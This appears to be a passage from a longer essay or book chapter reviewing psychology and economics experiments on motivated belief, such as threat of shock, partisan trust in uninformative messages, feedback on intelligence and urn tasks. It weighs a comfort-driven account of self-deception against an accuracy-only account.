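Researchers have run several experiments much like the one with the painting and the coin. In the closest match, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues used pain instead of a prize. They made one of two patterns a sign of danger, showed people one of the patterns at a time, and tested whether people became worse at recognising the one that signalled danger.

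### The threat of a shock

Sixty people took part, one at a time, in a laboratory in Amsterdam. Each did 216 trials, which went like this:

1. The screen tells the participant which tilt is dangerous for now, for example left.
2. A striped patch appears for 150 milliseconds, leaning slightly to the left or right.
3. The participant says which way it leaned, and how sure they are.
4. The participant waits for two to eight seconds. If the patch really leaned left, there is a one in three chance of an electric shock to the wrist, at a strength the participant has rated 7 to 9 out of 10 for pain.

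The shock depended on the patch, not the answer, so saying "right" offered no protection. People could win money for accurate answers, which gave them a reason to report what they had seen. Everyone did some trials in which left was dangerous and some in which right was, so a general tendency to see patches as leaning left would cancel out.

People identified 72.3 per cent of the harmless patches correctly but 68.6 per cent of the dangerous ones. The researchers found the same when they repeated the experiment with 50 people. They then ran it online, with losses of money instead of shocks. The gap in the table is how much more accurate people were about the pattern that was safe for them. The gaps in the first four rows are statistically adjusted.

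| People | What they judged | What they feared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Tilt of one patch | Electric shock | 4.1 points |
| 221 | Tilt of one patch | Losing 10p or £5 | 16.5 points |
| 426 | Overall tilt of eight patches | Losing £1 | 4.3 points |
| 407 | Whether more dots were red or blue | Losing £1 | 8.5 points |
| 300 | Tilt of one patch | Losing 50p | About 14 points |
| 300 | Tilt of one patch | Missing a gain of 50p | About −5 points |

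Across the first four experiments, accuracy averaged 78.1 per cent for safe patterns and 69.8 per cent for threatening ones. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the threat reduced people's advantage over guessing by almost a third.

Distrust like Omar's can't explain this, because nobody has reason to think that left-leaning patches become rarer when they become dangerous. A preference for one kind of mistake over the other is also an unlikely explanation. Half the patches were dangerous, so someone who followed Bayes' rule would, on average, put the chance of danger at 50 per cent. Participants in the shock experiment put it at 48.6 per cent on average, a small but statistically significant shortfall.

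In the experiment with the dots, the threat moved people's mistakes towards the safe answer and hardly added to them. Accuracy on trials without any threat was almost the same as the average for safe and threatening patterns together, so fear didn't simply make people less accurate. The gap was 8.3 points among the 81 per cent of people who understood that their answer didn't control the loss, against 9.7 for everyone else, so misunderstanding the instructions doesn't fully explain it.

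A defender of the narrow prediction account has a better reply. Participants knew beforehand which tilt was dangerous, so they could watch for the harmless one, and their wish may have affected what they noticed rather than how they weighed it. This could happen even more easily with the dots, because people could look for up to 40 seconds and stop counting once the safe colour seemed to be ahead. Experimenters could rule out both selective attention and early stopping by waiting until the pattern had disappeared to say which kind was dangerous. If the gap remained, wishes must affect how people interpret evidence they have already seen.

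### Clearer patterns, larger prizes and bigger losses

Engelmann and colleagues also wanted to know what makes the bias larger or smaller. They used a model related to Brunnermeier and Parker's, in which people trade comfort against the cost of being wrong. It gives

size of the bias = 2 × σ × q × Z / (M + 2λ)

Here σ is how much dread matters to the person, q is the chance of a shock after a dangerous pattern, and Z is how bad the shock is. M is the prize for accuracy, and λ is how hard it is to distort the belief. λ increases as the evidence gets clearer.

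Suppose σ × q × Z is 0.5 and λ is 4.5. With a prize of 1, the bias is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 percentage points. With a prize of 20, it falls to 1 / (20 + 9), or about 3.4 points.

As the model predicted, the gap was larger in all four experiments when the pattern was harder to make out. In the shock experiment, it was about 2.5 points for easy and medium patches and about 8 for the hardest ones. We would expect this from Kunda's limit, since people have more room to reach the conclusion they want when the evidence is vague.

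The model predicted the effect of payment less well. The researchers raised the prize from €1 to €20 in the shock experiment, and by as much as 200 times in the others, but the average bias didn't change significantly. In the second experiment, the gap was 16.6 points with the small prize and 17.0 with the large one. People did care about the money, since they took longer to answer and reported concentrating harder, but concentrating doesn't help much once the pattern has disappeared.

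In the dot task, the larger prize did make people slightly more accurate, and the bias shrank among the 38 per cent who said they sometimes counted. The 9 per cent who always counted were right 88 per cent of the time and showed little bias. People chose whether to count, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, payment seems to have worked by getting people to collect better evidence, and there is no sign that it made them weigh the same evidence more fairly.

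Raising the loss from 10p to £5 had less effect than the model implies. The gap grew by only 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant. However, people's ratings of their own anxiety rose only from 3.4 to 4.2 on a five-point scale. If the bias depends on how anxious people feel and not on the sum at stake, the increase in bias may be small, and 221 people are probably too few to detect it reliably.

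Engelmann and colleagues conclude that this kind of self-deception is nearly automatic and that only the clarity of the evidence limits it. If they are right, people are not making the trade-off that Brunnermeier and Parker describe. A person may misjudge a dangerous pattern whether the mistake costs 5p or £10.

The last two rows of the table come from an experiment that framed the same payments as either losses or gains. One group began with £16 and lost 50p whenever the bad pattern appeared, while the other gained 50p whenever the good one did. Both could expect to finish with £8. The first group was more anxious and showed the usual bias, but the second was slightly pessimistic. The second group may have been hedging, because a person who answers "no gain" wins the accuracy prize exactly when they win nothing else. The pessimism was not significant among people who described themselves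 as risk-seeking, who have less reason to hedge.

The bias appeared when people were afraid of losing something, not whenever a belief would make them richer. This fits the need account's emphasis on tension better than a general rule that people believe what they want. It may also explain why earlier experiments, which mostly offered gains, had mixed results. In an unpublished 2011 study, Guy Mayraz found that people given a stake in a price shifted their forecasts towards the price that would profit them, but Samir Huseynov and colleagues found pessimism when they tried to repeat the study.

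Whether the bias brings relief is less clear. Nobody measured whether people who mistook a dangerous patch for a harmless one felt calmer while they waited. People who reported more anxiety showed somewhat more bias, but the relationship was weak. We would expect this if anxiety caused the bias, but it doesn't suggest that the bias relieved the anxiety. Each belief also had to last only a few seconds, whereas the man with the drawer has kept his since June.

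### A message that should tell people nothing

Politics is harder to study this way because experimenters can't randomly assign people to a party, and participants already have opinions. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2024) gets around the second problem by sending each participant a message about their own guess.

The murder and manslaughter rate in the United States was 54 per million in 2008, just before Barack Obama became president. Participants had to say what it was in 2016. Suppose that a Republican guesses 60. The rest goes as follows:

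1. She has chosen 60 because she thinks the true figure is equally likely to be higher or lower.
2. She reads: "The answer is greater than your previous guess of 60." The message comes from either True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong. She doesn't know which.
3. True News would send this message only if the figure was above 60. By her own account, the chance of that was one half.
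4. Fake News would send it only if the figure was below 60. The chance of that was also one half.
5. The message was therefore equally likely to come from either source, and it tells her nothing about which one sent it.

If her credence that the message came from True News was 0.5 beforehand, it stays at 0.5 under Bayes' rule: (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. The same is true if the message says "less than". Her views on Obama make no difference because her guess already reflects them, and the message is about that guess. A Democrat who guesses 45, for example, gets a message comparing the answer with 45. Being slow to change her mind makes no difference either, because the message gives her no reason to change her credence.

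A Republican who wants to think that crime rose under Obama will welcome the message "greater than". If she trusts it more than she would have trusted "less than", a strong prior can't explain the difference.

Thaler put nine political questions of this kind to people recruited online and analysed the answers of the 897 who passed simple checks and preferred one party. On average, they rated messages that suited their party 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages that didn't. The gap was significant for eight of the nine questions and wider among stronger partisans. On questions with no political side, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, their trust was between these two levels. A preregistered replication a year later gave similar results.

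People also trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News on the political questions. This follows from the same bias. Someone whose guess is too high has often leaned that way for years, and the accurate message, that the answer is lower, goes against that leaning.

### Two ways to get the gap without a wish

The method depends on people choosing their guesses correctly. Suppose our Republican really thinks there is a 54.5 per cent chance that the figure is above 60. By Bayes' rule, she should then give "greater than" a 54.5 per cent chance of coming from True News and "less than" a 45.5 per cent chance, a gap of 9 points that involves no motive. People might make this mistake if they guessed in a hurry and then thought of more reasons that favoured their side when they saw the question again.

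Thaler found much the same gap among guesses that lay exactly midway between the person's own upper and lower bounds, which makes a lopsided range of expectations a less likely explanation. People also spent as long on messages they disliked as on ones they liked. Neither check can rule out a small, consistent error in the guesses, which would be enough to produce the gap.

The other possibility is that people brought their own idea of fake news with them, much like Omar's distrust of the dealer. Someone might assume, whatever the instructions say, that Fake News attacks her party 60 per cent of the time. A friendly message should then raise her credence that it came from True News to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or about 0.56, and a hostile one lower it to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.6), or about 0.45.

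Thaler points out that such a person would learn more from a friendly message than from a hostile one she trusted equally, so she should revise her guess more readily after the friendly one. The participants who could guess again showed no clear sign of this, but there were too few of them to be sure.

### Good news about strangers

Thaler used the same method to test whether people distort any news that would please them. The questions included how many children survive a form of leukaemia, how common infant mortality is and how happy other people say they are. A higher survival rate is good news to almost everyone, but it gives participants no reason to think better of themselves.

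| What the news favoured | Extra trust in welcome news | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The world in general | −0.2 points | 0.7 |
| The person's party | 5.3 points | 0.8 |
| The person's own score | 8.5 points | 2.7 |

The first result is precise enough that a bias of more than about a point and a half in either direction is unlikely. Thaler also asked 470 other people what they expected. Most thought welcome news of all three kinds would make people happier, but politics and personal scores were the only kinds for which most expected people to trust the welcome version more.

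This is hard to reconcile with models in which comfort alone distorts beliefs. On Brunnermeier and Parker's theory, for instance, anyone who enjoys thinking that sick children recover should overestimate how many do, because the mistake would do them almost no harm. Thaler concludes that something else must also be involved, such as self-image, persuading others or the person's own prospects. The shock experiments narrow the possibilities. A striped patch has no bearing on anyone's self-image and there is no one to persuade, yet people's judgement shifted when they themselves might get hurt.

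So the need account explains the results better when it is limited to beliefs that protect the believer from a threat. The news about leukaemia may be sad to read, but few readers have much to protect by disbelieving it. A parent of a child with leukaemia might respond differently, but the experiments did not require participants to be in that position.

### Feedback on intelligence and looks

In an older line of research, people receive news about themselves. A participant takes an intelligence test, estimates how likely she is to be in the top half, gets a hint about whether she is, and estimates again. She knows how often such hints are right. Suppose her first estimate is 50 per cent and the hint is right 70 per cent of the time. She should go up to 70 per cent after good news or down to 30 after bad. If she would go up only to 65 after good news and down only to 40 after bad, she responds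 too little to both, but more to the good news.

David Eil and Justin Rao found this preference for good news in 2011, when they gave people feedback on their intelligence and attractiveness. They used questions to measure each person's full range of expectations before and after the news. Mobius, Niederle and colleagues also found it among the undergraduates who took their IQ test.

Others did not. *Good News and Bad News are Still News* (Coutts, 2017) reported the opposite, with people giving more weight to bad news. The version published in 2019 compares news about the participant, news about money, and news that was neither good nor bad. People updated in much the same way in all three cases. If they treat neutral news as they treat news about themselves, any unevenness in their learning probably isn't due to what they want.

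Thaler suggests one reason feedback experiments have had mixed results. People in them consistently learn too little from all the feedback they get, and this can be enough to hide a modest preference for good news.

Money produces little bias either. In *Belief updating*, Barron (2021) found no preference for good news in a financial task, and people updated their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Together with the experiment that compared losses with gains, this suggests that a coin toss for £50 would probably not shift many people's views about a painting, but that taking £50 from them first might.

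According to Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, Yanshuo Hu and Stella Papadokonstantaki reported experiments in 2025 in which the preference for good news about oneself was strongest when people knew how accurate the feedback was and disappeared when the accuracy was ambiguous. With the striped patches, by contrast, vagueness made the bias worse. The two kinds of vagueness are different, because a blurred pattern can look like the safe one, whereas someone who doesn't know how good a test is may learn little from it, whatever the result. Still, the findings suggest that ambiguity doesn't always help people fool themselves.

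Qiao also describes a 2026 manuscript by Ruchi Avtar and Alex Ballyk, who asked people who had received a message about themselves which of two sources had sent it. One source was more informative than the other. People tended to give the answer that flattered them. The man with the bank statements does something similar when he trusts a reassuring colleague more than his sister.

### Waiting for the truth, and forgetting it

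Some feedback experiments tell people their real result soon afterwards, and others don't. In 2022, Christoph Drobner tested whether this matters. Qiao reports that people favoured good news when they didn't expect to learn their real result right away, but treated good and bad news alike when they did.

The need account can easily explain this, since a flattering belief is of little use if it will be disproved in ten minutes. The commenters who discussed Alexander's lion similarly predicted more distortion where errors have slow consequences. On the narrow prediction account, the timing of the announcement should make no difference, because it is no evidence about the score. A defender of that account could say that people think harder when they expect to be proved wrong. That would explain why they became more accurate, but not why the careless ones erred on the flattering side. Those people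 might have erred that way because most of them started with a high opinion of themselves. A comparison group of people with low opinions of themselves could test this.

People may also accept bad news and later forget it. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (2020), Florian Zimmermann found that the effect of bad feedback faded as people's memory of it did. This matters for the need account because it concerns how beliefs persist, which most of the other experiments don't examine. Someone could pass every test of fair updating on the day she gets the feedback and still return to her old opinion by the following month.

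However, memory is selective even when nothing is at stake. People may find it easier to remember what fits with their other beliefs, and a poor score fits less well with the beliefs of someone who expects to do well. The case of Frances, who has thought she is worthless for fifteen years, can help tell these explanations apart. She should forget her bad appraisals first if people forget what hurts, but her good ones first if people forget what doesn't fit.

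As Engelmann and colleagues note, Zimmermann also found that incentives can reduce the bias in recall. People who can remember a bad result when they are paid to haven't completely forgotten it. They may need a reason to search their memory, or they may have known the result all along and preferred not to say.

### Two carts and a purple ball

In most of these experiments, it is obvious which news is good. In ordinary life, people often have to interpret the news first, and what they want to be true could affect their interpretation. Qiao tested this with 193 students at Purdue University.

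The students saw two carts, each holding an urn marked X and an urn marked Y. In one of the problems, the urns contained these proportions of purple balls:

| | Urn X | Urn Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cart A | 70% | 25% |
| Cart B | 35% | 85% |

The computer picked a cart and an urn at random and drew a ball, which was purple. The students had to say how likely it was that the ball came from an X urn. If the computer was using cart A, the answer is 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.25), or 74 per cent. If it was using cart B, the answer is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.85), or 29 per cent. The carts are therefore two explanations of the same ball, one under which it probably came from an X urn and one under which it probably did not.

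A Bayesian allows for both carts and answers 49 per cent. But some people pick whichever explanation fits best and ignore the other. Purple is more common in cart B, so they assume cart B and answer 29 per cent.

In one half of the experiment, students earned the same whichever urn the computer had used. In the other half, they earned more if it was X. In Qiao's model, wanting X makes people give the X urns too much weight. If they count them 1.5 times, the Bayesian's answer rises from 49 to 59 per cent, and the answer of the person who picks one explanation rises from 29 to 38 per cent. If they count them 1.8 times, the Bayesian's answer rises to 63 per cent, while the other person's jumps to 83 per cent because cart A now seems to fit better than cart B.

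Qiao sorted the students by how they answered when they had no stake in the result. About two thirds (132) resembled Bayesians, 33 picked the explanation that fitted best, and 28 hardly moved from where they started. When X paid more, answers shifted towards it by 1.7 points overall. The shift was 8.4 points among students who picked one explanation but only 0.5 among those who resembled Bayesians, which could easily be chance. Of seven students who had been close to the best-fit answer in the problem above, six jumped to roughly the answer that cart A implied.

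If this is right, the way a person reasons determines how much a wish can change what they believe. Ruth, for example, can explain Derek's coffee by supposing that he is friendly or that he wants a favour. If she keeps both explanations in mind, a wish can shift her belief a little. If she always settles on one, a slight preference could be enough to make her switch to the other, and she would feel she had found the better explanation.

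The main finding is based on 33 students. Under different assumptions about how people make errors, that group grows to 63 students and its shift drops to 4.9 points, still larger than the shift for the others. Qiao also predicted that the shift would be greatest when the two carts fitted almost equally well, and the data showed a trend in that direction that was not significant. When Qiao compared only the half that each student did first, the overall shift was 1.3 points and no longer significant.

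It is also unclear whether these students needed anything, since an X urn was worth only an extra 20 tokens, or about 13 cents. The higher payment might just have drawn their attention to the X urns, and someone who compares only those will find purple more common in cart A. Making X urns cost students money would test whether desire or attention explains the result. Their beliefs should then shift away from X if they fear losing money, but still towards X if they are only paying more attention to it.

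### Paying people to be right about politics

People sometimes give political answers they don't believe, as some Trump voters probably did when they said the emptier of two inauguration photographs showed more people. Researchers can try to prevent this by paying for correct answers, but the results are hard to interpret.

Suppose 60 per cent of one party's supporters say unemployment rose last year, compared with 40 per cent of the other's. Researchers offer a dollar for the right answer, and the gap falls from 20 points to 8. The money may have made people think harder and change their minds. Or they may have known the answer from the start and admitted it for the dollar. In that case most of the gap was never a difference in belief, and there is no false belief for either account to explain.

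Varying when researchers mention the dollar could help show what it changes. If people see the figures first and learn about the dollar only when they answer, it can't affect how they read the figures. If the payment works just as well then, it is probably changing what people say or how hard they search their memory. If it works only when people hear about it before they see the figures, it has more likely changed how they took in the evidence.

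Thaler paid participants for accuracy in *The Fake News Effect* and still found the 9-point gap, but the payment was small. Each point a participant scored raised the chance of winning $10 by a tenth of a percentage point, so it was worth about a cent. Someone who privately thought a message was equally likely to be true or false could expect 75 points for saying so and 74 for claiming a 6 in 10 chance that it was true. A partisan could therefore give an answer that favored her side over one she believed, at an expected cost of about a cent. Thaler cites work by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues in which people gave up money to make a political statement, so a larger payment might not have ruled out such answers either.

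Thaler replies that a Bayesian who only wanted to show support for a party would already have done so in the first guess, and would have no reason to go further after a message that carries no information. But when people guessed again, they were more likely to follow the message if it favoured their party. This is decent evidence that they were sincere, although someone who enjoys cheering for their party may do so at every chance.

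Outside politics, paying people for accuracy has mostly failed to remove their optimism. Engelmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey offered football fans up to $50 for accurate predictions, and the fans still expected too much of their own team. The money gave any fans who were only pretending a good reason to stop, but it gave no new evidence about the team to those who believed what they said.

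### What each account predicted

In the table, the need account holds that comfort affects how people weigh evidence, and the prediction account is the narrow version, which holds that only accuracy does. Payment is the least useful of the five for deciding between them, because supporters of the need account disagree about whether people deceive themselves less when it costs them more.

| What researchers changed | Need account | Narrow prediction account | What they found |
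|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Beliefs move towards the welcome answer, and further when more depends on it | No movement | Movement with losses but not gains, and no clear increase with larger losses (Engelmann and colleagues); none in Barron's financial task; 1.7 points in Qiao's |
| Anxiety | People are worse at recognising a pattern that threatens them | Equal accuracy, unless people watch for the safe pattern | 4 points worse with shocks, and 4 to 17 points worse with losses of money |
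| Clarity of evidence | Less bias when evidence is clear | No bias to reduce | Less bias with clear patterns; but with feedback about oneself, most bias when people knew its accuracy |
| Payment for accuracy | Less bias if people weigh comfort against cost; no change if the process is automatic | More accuracy where effort brings better evidence | No change in average bias; less among some people who counted dots; less bias in recall |
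| Delay | More bias when the truth is far off, and bad news fades sooner than good | No effect of when the truth arrives; people forget whatever fits least | More bias when people expected no immediate answer; bad feedback faded from memory |
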